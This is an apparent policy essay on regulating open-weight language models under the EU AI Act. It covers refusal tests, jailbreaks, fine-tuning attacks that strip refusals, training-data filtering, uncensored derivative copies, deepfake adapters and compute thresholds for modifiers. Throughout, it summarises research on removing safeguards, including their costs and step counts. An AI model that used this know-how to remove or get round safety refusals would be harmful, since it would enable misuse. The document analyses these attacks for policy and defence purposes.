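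The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software, even when the testers added a published jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals. But it refused none of the 10 tasks they set from a benchmark that asks for working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

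The two results are compatible if SaferAI's hacking tasks, like CAISI's benchmark tasks, included no stated criminal purpose. That seems likely, since hacking benchmarks rarely include one. GLM-5.2 apparently refuses people who say they want to commit a crime but helps people who don't say so. This does little to stop criminals, though it was useful to Hugging Face's investigators.

Both organisations measured something close to A(0). CAISI calls its figures a lower bound because it didn't test any copy with the refusals removed. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused every request, a regulator would have learned only how the unmodified model behaves. That is still useful to know, since most users never modify a model and some would-be criminals won't make the effort.

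### Why trained refusals are shallow

A developer trains a language model in two main phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text and picks up facts and skills, including dangerous ones. During post-training, which is usually much shorter, the developer rewards the model for good answers and for refusing dangerous requests. This mostly changes when the model uses what it has learned, and the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes such training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain.

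Someone who wants a model's help with a dangerous pathogen therefore only has to train it to stop refusing, which takes far less data and computing power than teaching it virology. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning weakened refusals, even when the examples were harmless, in both open models and closed models that customers could fine-tune.

Researchers have since tried to build post-training safeguards that resist tampering. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects so that it can't produce a coherent answer. But O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.) For a model with dangerous knowledge and good refusals, A is low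 at a budget of zero and jumps as soon as the attacker can do a short training run. A regulator should assume that a determined user can remove any refusals the developer has trained into an open model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI made this assumption before it published gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company attacked its own model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't train a model of this quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to bring the refusal rate close to zero without damaging the model's general abilities, and to train it further in biology and hacking.

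One of their biology tests asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts score roughly 20 per cent. The published model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the altered version scored higher than the experts. Anyone who saw only the zero might have concluded that the model knew nothing useful. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which probably matters more to somebody trying to make a pathogen.

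The hacking results were less dramatic. The published model had not refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and extra training raised its score by less than the margin of error. In the most realistic tests, which simulate a whole computer network, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also scored lower at hacking. On another set of biology tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

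Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered gpt-oss with two more Chinese open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models at biology. But on most of the biology tests, at least one of the others already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public, but wouldn't significantly advance them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model fell short of "High" in both fields.

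OpenAI altered only its own model, so the comparison with the other open models was uneven. Attackers could presumably get more out of the Chinese models by altering them too, so the test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried to train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at what each release adds, because a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level.

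Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI used its own framework and made the decision without external oversight. SecureBio's involvement only partly answers this objection, since OpenAI still decided what to do about the results. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting any comparable tests. Because worst-case testing is voluntary, it provides no information about models whose developers skip it.

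### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text, and for the others they filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

The filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, judged the rest. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total.

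The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training the model. For a training run that costs $140,000, roughly the price of a run at the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, filtering would cost a little over $1,000. The share should be even smaller for a bigger model, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it. These figures exclude the time experts spend labelling examples for the classifier.

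The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions about subjects that are close to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. A model can get 46 per cent right on the public version of this test just by always picking the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance.

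The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text missing from their training data. The models still resisted, for more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A start-up that fine-tunes a filtered model on court decisions is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

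### How far the resistance goes

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which costs between $70 and $140 at $2 to $4 an hour for each chip. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run many more. They expect the main obstacle to be the training material. The harmless substitute dataset and test questions they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to create. Material on actual weapons would take rarer expertise and be riskier to collect. This might well stop an amateur, but it is much less likely to stop a government with its own weapons scientists.

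The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When the team included a passage containing the answer, the models answered correctly. An attacker could supply such passages by connecting the model to a search engine, although a person who can find a passage can usually also read it. Adding circuit breaking to the filter reduced this weakness. None of the defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

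It is also uncertain how well the results apply to large models. By the usual formula, training one of these took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP,

less than a quarter of the amount at which the EU's duties begin. The models were weaker than others of their size and had no training as chatbots. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing biology from what it knows about related subjects.

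The filter didn't lower the models' scores on general knowledge, but the team left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because they overlap too much with the dangerous material. Those are the fields where honest users would be most likely to notice a gap, and somebody developing vaccines might find a filtered model much less useful. O'Brien and colleagues think better classifiers could reduce how much useful text the filter removes.

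Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can produce rude text or offer help to a criminal without any precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a few documents that a developer can leave out.

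Partly filtering training data may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well at biology. The comparison isn't conclusive because these are different models, but half of a large biology collection may be enough to learn the subject.

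### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Hacking is harder to filter because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot tried it in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to its open model Kimi K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

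To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them. Both versions had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with up to three attempts each. The table gives the scores reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
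| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and even that reduction may be partly due to chance. All four percentages are consistent with a test of just 21 tasks, of which the models solved 7, 19, 17 and 18. They could also come from a larger test, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer because of the cuts.

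The small effect doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text before their models had learned anything, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Whatever K3 had already learned about security was still in the weights when Moonshot began cutting training material. Also, a model that is very good at finding mistakes in code will be fairly good at exploiting them, even if it was never trained on hacking.

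The published scores also don't show what happens when someone puts the security material back. That material would probably be much easier to replace than material on biological weapons, because security researchers publish much of their work.

Moonshot was mainly trying to avoid publishing anything beyond what was already available. By its own account, K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier calls this a serious argument but notes that it depends on an internal test outsiders can't check. He also praises Moonshot for publishing the comparison. A regulator could ask other developers for the same with-and-without figures, which are far more informative than a company's statement that it "filtered" its data.

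### Turning the evidence into duties

A law can still require developers to report refusal rates, but regulators should treat them only as evidence about ordinary use. A worst-case test is better evidence about misuse, and it doesn't always require OpenAI's budget. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and training the model with a web browser. A drafter could start with a cheap version of the test, in which the developer removes the refusals, connects ordinary tools and repeats the tests it would have run anyway. Only models that come close to a dangerous level would then need expensive training by specialists. Most developers would avoid that expense, since a week of fine-tuning probably won't add expert-level weapons capabilities to a model that can do very little even with its refusals removed.

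The rule has to describe the attacker, including their budget, skills, training data and tools. Otherwise a developer can test against a weak attacker and truthfully report that the safeguards held. A resistance figure such as "resists 10,000 steps" also means little unless the developer says what the steps contained. O'Brien and colleagues found it hard to compare their attacks with earlier ones because studies differ in so many details. A developer that wants to argue that its model adds nothing to what people can already download should test the other models with their refusals removed too.

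The regulator should see the results before the weights are published. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). This shows that a short delay is practical even in a competitive market. Whether the delay makes the published model safer depends on the controls. Better refusals won't stop somebody who removes them, but the two weeks could be useful for measuring what the model can do without them.

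Regulators can reasonably ask open developers to filter training data, since filtering happens before release. This makes sense for dangerous biology, and perhaps for chemistry. For hacking, the evidence so far is too weak to justify a duty. The duty should fall on whoever pretrains the model, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can't change what that model has already learned. OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer could cut a lot of text and still end up with a model with knowledge of the subject, so the developer should also have to show that the knowledge is missing and stays missing after a specified amount of fine-tuning.

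The developer would have to record what it removed and how it checked. O'Brien and colleagues mention several large developers that say they filter their data, but none gives precise details. A public list of the removed documents would help anyone trying to build a weapon find useful material, so O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private. The details belong in a confidential file for the regulator. In the EU, that file is the technical documentation that the open-source exemption waives.

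### Closed models fail too

Developers of open models can fairly repeat MacCarthy's point that closed models also lose their safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many kinds of requests, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If someone with no technical skill can get past a closed model's refusals by pasting in text, it seems unfair to demand more of a developer whose model has to be fine-tuned first.

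When xAI or Google learns of a jailbreak, it can block the prompt, close accounts or switch the model off, which an open developer can't do to downloaded copies. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A gang that uses a model to run ransomware attacks needs it every day, so a closed developer that cuts the gang off after a month prevents most of the damage. Someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen may get it before the company notices. Monitoring a closed model helps less in that case, and it matters more whether the model learned the dangerous information in training at all. Filtering that information out of the training data is therefore useful for closed models too, and it still works if someone steals the weights.

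Some defences would still protect people if every safeguard in a model failed, whether the model was open or closed. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cybersecurity standards for power grids and other critical infrastructure, neither of which an AI developer can provide alone.

A duty to filter dangerous biology could therefore apply to open and closed developers alike, but it would burden open developers more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed provider could filter its model and then give trusted scientists access to a database of the missing material, because the model can use information in the prompt. The provider can refuse that access to everyone else. An open developer can also publish a filtered model, but it can't give the missing knowledge to vaccine researchers alone unless it also runs a controlled service.

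## Tracing modified copies

A developer can filter and test only the model it publishes, but many people download a version someone else has changed. The EU's exemption depends on the original release, including its licence and the information published with it. Users of changed versions benefit only if both reach them too.

### Four kinds of derivative

A fine-tuned model is a complete new set of weights. Its maker can tag the original model on the new model's Hugging Face page, and anyone can follow that tag back to the original. If the maker leaves out the tag, the new model appears not to be based on another model.

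An adapter is much smaller. Its maker leaves the original weights alone and trains a few extra numbers that adjust them. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each large grid of weights W becomes

W + B × A,

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1 per cent as many. An adapter does nothing without the original model, so its maker has to say somewhere which model it fits. The connection can still disappear if someone adds the two together and publishes the result as a complete model.

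A merged model combines the weights of two or more parent models. The parents may have conflicting licences, and none of their safety tests cover the merged model.

A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The copy behaves much like the original and often keeps its name, but its origin cannot always be traced. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of language models with their safeguards removed, could not identify the original model for 6.3 per cent of its entries. Most of these were repackaged versions of models with invented names.

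### A family of 147 models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the tags to reconstruct family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM.

IBM's base model, at the root of the tree, has 18 children. Thirteen are compressed copies with no children of their own, presumably because people make such copies to run them. The other five are fine-tuned models, and two of those have children. One of the two has many more children than the other, and its descendants branch again. The base model has 146 descendants, and the family spans five generations. Some other families span nearly 40.

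IBM's documentation, however thorough, can describe only the models IBM made. Someone using a model at the bottom of the tree would have to read the page of every model above it to learn what each modifier changed. A single missing tag would stop them from tracing the model back to IBM.

### What disappears on the way down

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links. The licences differed in 14.98 per cent of the links, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive licences towards permissive or copyleft ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the licence. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids those uses. The new licence doesn't cancel Google's terms, so a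 company that relies on it alone may break those terms without knowing they apply.

A change rate of 15 per cent adds up over several generations. If every step carried the same independent risk, a licence would survive n steps with probability

0.85ⁿ.

For four steps this is about 0.52, so nearly half of such models would have lost the original licence. The true share is probably lower, because a model that already has a permissive licence is less likely to change it.

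Modified models also tend to have less documentation. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may be fine for a compressed copy that links to the original, but it is a bigger problem for a fine-tuned model because the parent's card won't cover what the modifier changed. Children also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English, so the parent's usage information may no longer apply.

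More licence terms are lost when programmers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed popular models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence. Licences written for AI models, which often restrict how people may use them, survived in only 0.4 per cent of cases. Not all of these omissions are clear violations, because some programs fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run, and their developers may not have to repeat its terms.

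The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found that, among applications built on models with a full licence text and copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent kept the model's notice. Yet 74.2 per cent of the applications in the audit had a proper licence and notice for their own code, so most of these programmers evidently know how to write them.

These losses matter less for the EU's exemption than they might seem, because many of the restrictive licences that disappear never qualified for it. Apache 2.0 and MIT have few conditions to lose. A derivative of an exempt model can lose the notices, the usage information and any safety restriction that the Commission's guidelines allow. A mislabelled licence is more worrying. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and labels the result Apache 2.0, it appears to meet the licence condition, although the modifier can't grant rights that Meta has kept.

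### Who supplies the copies

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the company's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025 for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day to filter out repeated automated downloads. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70 per cent before 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while that of individuals with no listed affiliation rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

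Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. They make models smaller or convert them to formats that popular programs can open. Users may therefore get a model from a group that neither trained it nor tested it for dangers, and may never visit the original developer's page.

The original models come from a much smaller group. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models. The share of new derivatives based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Alibaba released a new generation of Qwen that February, and the report puts Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40 per cent or more. The count leaves out compressed copies made for personal computers, derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and any derivative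 whose maker didn't tag the parent model.

So many people build on Qwen that any gap in Alibaba's documentation affects a large part of the ecosystem. Alibaba scored zero on risks and safeguards in the 2025 transparency index, so developers who modified Qwen had little information about either to pass on.

### Counting harmful copies

Some derivatives are made to do harm. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 image model variants on one sharing platform that were labelled for making realistic pictures of specific real people. These variants had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and about 80 per cent were adapters. Some of the people depicted were not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

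The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models from that platform and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were designed to depict real people, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. The researchers found no suggestion that the people had consented. Many of the models seemed intended for sexual images, though few makers said so. A downloaded model can produce any number of pictures, so the download count doesn't show how many pictures people made.

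Such models made up 18.5 per cent of the variants on the first platform but 3.8 per cent on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules forbid content published without the consent of the people it represents, but the first platform's rules didn't clearly ban the models themselves. This may explain part of the difference, but the two platforms also attract different users, and the researchers selected the variants differently on each.

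The developer of the original image model may have met every condition of the exemption. The harmful part is in a small adapter that somebody else trained later, so nobody could find it by reading the original licence or documentation.

Three studies have counted language models with their safeguards removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The platform had flagged only about one in six of these modified models under its content policy. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 by September 2025. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

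The similar totals are partly a coincidence, because the studies used different methods and periods. Sokhansanj searched for keywords and probably included some models that still had their safeguards. 10a Labs used a language model to sort its search results, and nobody checked the sorting by hand. The download figures differ much more. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million, while the average in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 15,461 per model, implies about 179 million. Both figures count downloads rather than users, and one person or program can download a model many times.

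The modifications make models more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 such requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the ordinary ones with 19.2 per cent. The test measured only whether the models complied, so it doesn't show that their answers would help anyone commit a serious crime.

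10a Labs calculates that people repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, and without those models the average is about 1.9. Deleting an original still often leaves copies under other accounts or on other sites. Three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, which suggests that removing a large repackager's account can have more effect than removing a single original.

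The same study found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend models without safeguards. It classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses, and the largest group was general chatbots.

### What an exemption for one release can miss

The EU exempts developers of open models from having to give information to companies that build on them, partly because the developers have already published much of it. But a company that chooses a modified copy may find only a short, automatically generated model card and an incorrect licence label. The version it uses may also behave differently from the model the original developer tested, especially since fine-tuning can remove refusals.

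Requiring the waived documents again wouldn't solve this, because they too would describe only the original model. They would help a company compare a modified copy with the original, but the company would still have to find out what the modifiers had done. The loss of information as models are modified and passed on is therefore a stronger argument for tracking modified copies than for ending the exemption.

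Stricter conditions on the exemption would not affect most modifiers either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original model's training compute, and compressing a model or training an adapter takes far less. These modifiers have no duties under this part of the Act, so they do not need the exemption.

### Most copies do little harm

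A duty to document every derivative would be hard to justify, because most of the paperwork would probably describe models that hardly anyone uses. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 148,729 of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had even one "like" in August 2025. Longpre and colleagues found that more than half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and that these models accounted for only 2.4 per cent of all downloads. Both counts include original models as well as derivatives.

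Sokhansanj found 8,608 models with their safeguards removed, about 0.4 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. Their combined downloads were only slightly higher than those of one popular Qwen model. But a rarely used model can still do serious harm, so low downloads are more reassuring about everyday misuse than about catastrophic misuse.

Outsiders can also see far more of this activity than of changes to closed models. Researchers could count deepfake adapters, compare thousands of licences and test altered models because the files and tags were public. Customers can fine-tune closed models too, but only the company that runs a model can look up how many fine-tuned versions exist or what they are for.

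Public records don't cover models that people share privately. They also show almost nothing about how people use open models, because these run on users' own computers, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out.

Few people seem to check the public records for breaches of the AI Act either. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched about a million discussions on Hugging Face and found 15 that reported alleged violations. One user had started ten of them, and in three cases other people reported that user as spam. Of about two million model cards, only 1,012 mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Nearly all of those claimed compliance or stated who was responsible for it, without explaining how anyone had complied.

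To help key information stay with modified copies, the exemption could require developers to include the licence text, the exact model version and a summary of its safety tests in the download itself, in a machine-readable format. The licence could also require derivatives to name their parent model, since the Commission already accepts conditions about giving credit. Many modifiers would ignore this requirement, but fine-tuning and compression tools could copy the information automatically. A few repackagers supply a large share of downloads, so many users would benefit even if only those few adopted such tools.

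## Assigning responsibility to modifiers, hosts and deployers

Better labels would show users where a modified copy came from, but not who is responsible for it. The original developer released a different model and may not know that the copy exists. The remaining candidates are whoever changed the model, the website that distributes the copy, the company whose computers run it and the organisation that uses it.

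### The one-third rule

The AI Act makes providers responsible for general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

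A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 111 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes

6 × (111 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The exact product is a hair under 10²⁵, so the laboratory can still claim the open-source exemption. A third of it is 3.3 × 10²⁴. A start-up then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of court decisions, about as much text as a hundred novels:

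6 × (111 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

That is some 500,000 times less than the threshold, and the size of the model has nothing to do with it. Let N be the number of active parameters, D the number of tokens in the original training and d the number in the fine-tuning. The start-up becomes a provider when

6 × N × d > (6 × N × D) ÷ 3.

Both sides contain 6 × N, so the condition reduces to

d > D ÷ 3.

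For ordinary fine-tuning, the rule therefore depends on the number of tokens, and the start-up would need more than five trillion to reach the threshold. The table shows what different changes to this model would take, assuming, as in the earlier estimate of training costs, that a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Change | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold | Chip time |
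|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with another model | None | Almost none | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning on court decisions | 10 million | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1/500,000 | $9 |
| Fine-tuning as long as the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1/17,000 | $280 |
| Reaching the fixed threshold for models without systemic risk | 50 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 1/100 | $46,000 |
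| Reaching a third of the original compute | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | $4.6 million |

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and it didn't want to treat modifiers differently according to the size of the model they picked. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

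The fixed threshold makes the rule stricter for modifiers when the laboratory keeps its token count secret. A modifier who knows how many tokens the laboratory used can train on five trillion before becoming a provider, but one who can't find out or estimate the figure has to stop at 50 billion, a hundredth as many.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has fairly light duties if the original model has no systemic risk. The documentation has to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data used for it. A modifier outside the EU must appoint a representative. A modifier who publishes the result under a qualifying licence is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements.

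The modifier of a systemic-risk model goes from having no duties to nearly all of them. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for such models.

### Small changes with large effects

The amount of text used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how the model will change. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. The experiments on refusals and filtered models suggest the same. Even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 1/600 of the tokens that would have made the attacker a provider.

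A lower threshold wouldn't solve this. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes preliminary guidelines with a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for developers who change their own models. The start-up could still train on 4.5 billion tokens if that figure applied to it, 450 times as many as it used. Any compute threshold low enough to cover someone who removes a model's refusals would also cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model for harmless reasons.

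It is unclear whether the guidelines already cover such changes. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the core test and the compute threshold as a rule of thumb. On that reading, someone who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model might become its provider after an afternoon's work. But the European Commission's FAQ tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier below the threshold could reasonably rely on that. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, rightly warns that it isn't always clear who bears the burden.

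Hacker and Holweg, writing about a draft of the guidelines, would keep the compute threshold and add a short risk check, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier would become a provider by crossing the threshold or by making a change that the check shows to be seriously risky. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the check. Training on hate speech would fail, and so would changing the weights to disable refusals, even if it took little compute. They would also apply the check to changes that don't alter the weights, such as connecting a model to a nuclear agency's documents.

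This approach tracks the actual danger much more closely than a numerical threshold does, but it offers less certainty. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses somebody of a crime. They would treat the company as a provider because the check should have revealed this risk. A local newspaper that trained a model on its own archive could be treated the same way. People who remove safeguards to commit crimes won't carry out the check.

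A drafter could get most of the benefit from a short list of changes that trigger duties regardless of how much compute they use: disabling refusals or other safeguards, and training the model on material about a few specified hazardous subjects. Honest modifiers would know whether they had made either change. Those who had could be required to disclose it on the model's page and repeat the original developer's published safety tests, without taking on every duty of a provider.

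### The gap between developer and user

Because the laboratory in the example published its model openly, the present rules don't require it to give the AI Office technical documentation. The start-up is far below the threshold, so it has no duties as a model provider. A law firm downloads the start-up's version and uses it to draft contracts, which isn't a high-risk use. The laboratory is formally still the only provider of a general-purpose model in this chain, but its duties cover the model it released and its own later work on that model, not the start-up's changes. Nobody has to document or test the version that the law firm uses.

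This may be acceptable for contracts, since the law firm has good reason to check its work. Hacker and Holweg give a worse example, in which a company fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and releases the result as a chatbot. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, and the high-risk rules don't cover an ordinary chatbot. Unless the company counts as a provider, nobody has to assess how much more dangerous the model has become. Hacker and Holweg therefore argue that some modifiers must count as providers. The Commission agrees in principle, but its threshold excludes this company unless it has trillions of tokens of hate speech to train on.

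The AI Act's rules on systems fill part of the gap. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that anyone who modifies a system and makes it high-risk may become its provider. This doesn't require any training. Hacker and Holweg say that a personnel department becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it uses ChatGPT to screen a few job applications, even if a person checks the results. This puts the provider's duties on the organisation that chose the high-risk use, whether the model was open or closed. However, the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027. They also depend on a system's purpose, so they don't help with a general chatbot that has lost its safeguards.

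Publishers of open systems should be careful how they describe them. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. A sentence in the instructions excluding them could save a small project from many duties. A company that ignored the exclusion and used the system to screen applicants would then be responsible for that use.

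The guidelines also shift responsibility when a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its distribution and use in the EU. Whoever then builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. The exclusion must also cover products that contain the model. A licence that only excludes people based in the EU, like Meta's for its multimodal Llama 4 models, may not be enough, because an American company could still build the model into software and sell that software in the EU.

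A company that takes over as provider may be unable to fulfil the role, because it would have to summarise training data it has never seen and document a training process it had no part in. It would then have to choose another model or persuade the original developer to help.

### What publishers write about the Act

Few people who publish on Hugging Face mention the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also searched the description pages of models, datasets and applications on the site. Of 4.2 million pages, 1,394 referred to the Act in a relevant way, or about one in 3,000. Some 81 per cent of those contained statements about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some publishers said they complied, while others told users in the EU that compliance was the users' responsibility.

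A sentence telling users to obey the law may be useful as a warning, but it doesn't transfer any duties to them. The Act assigns duties according to what people do, so the provider must still have a copyright policy.

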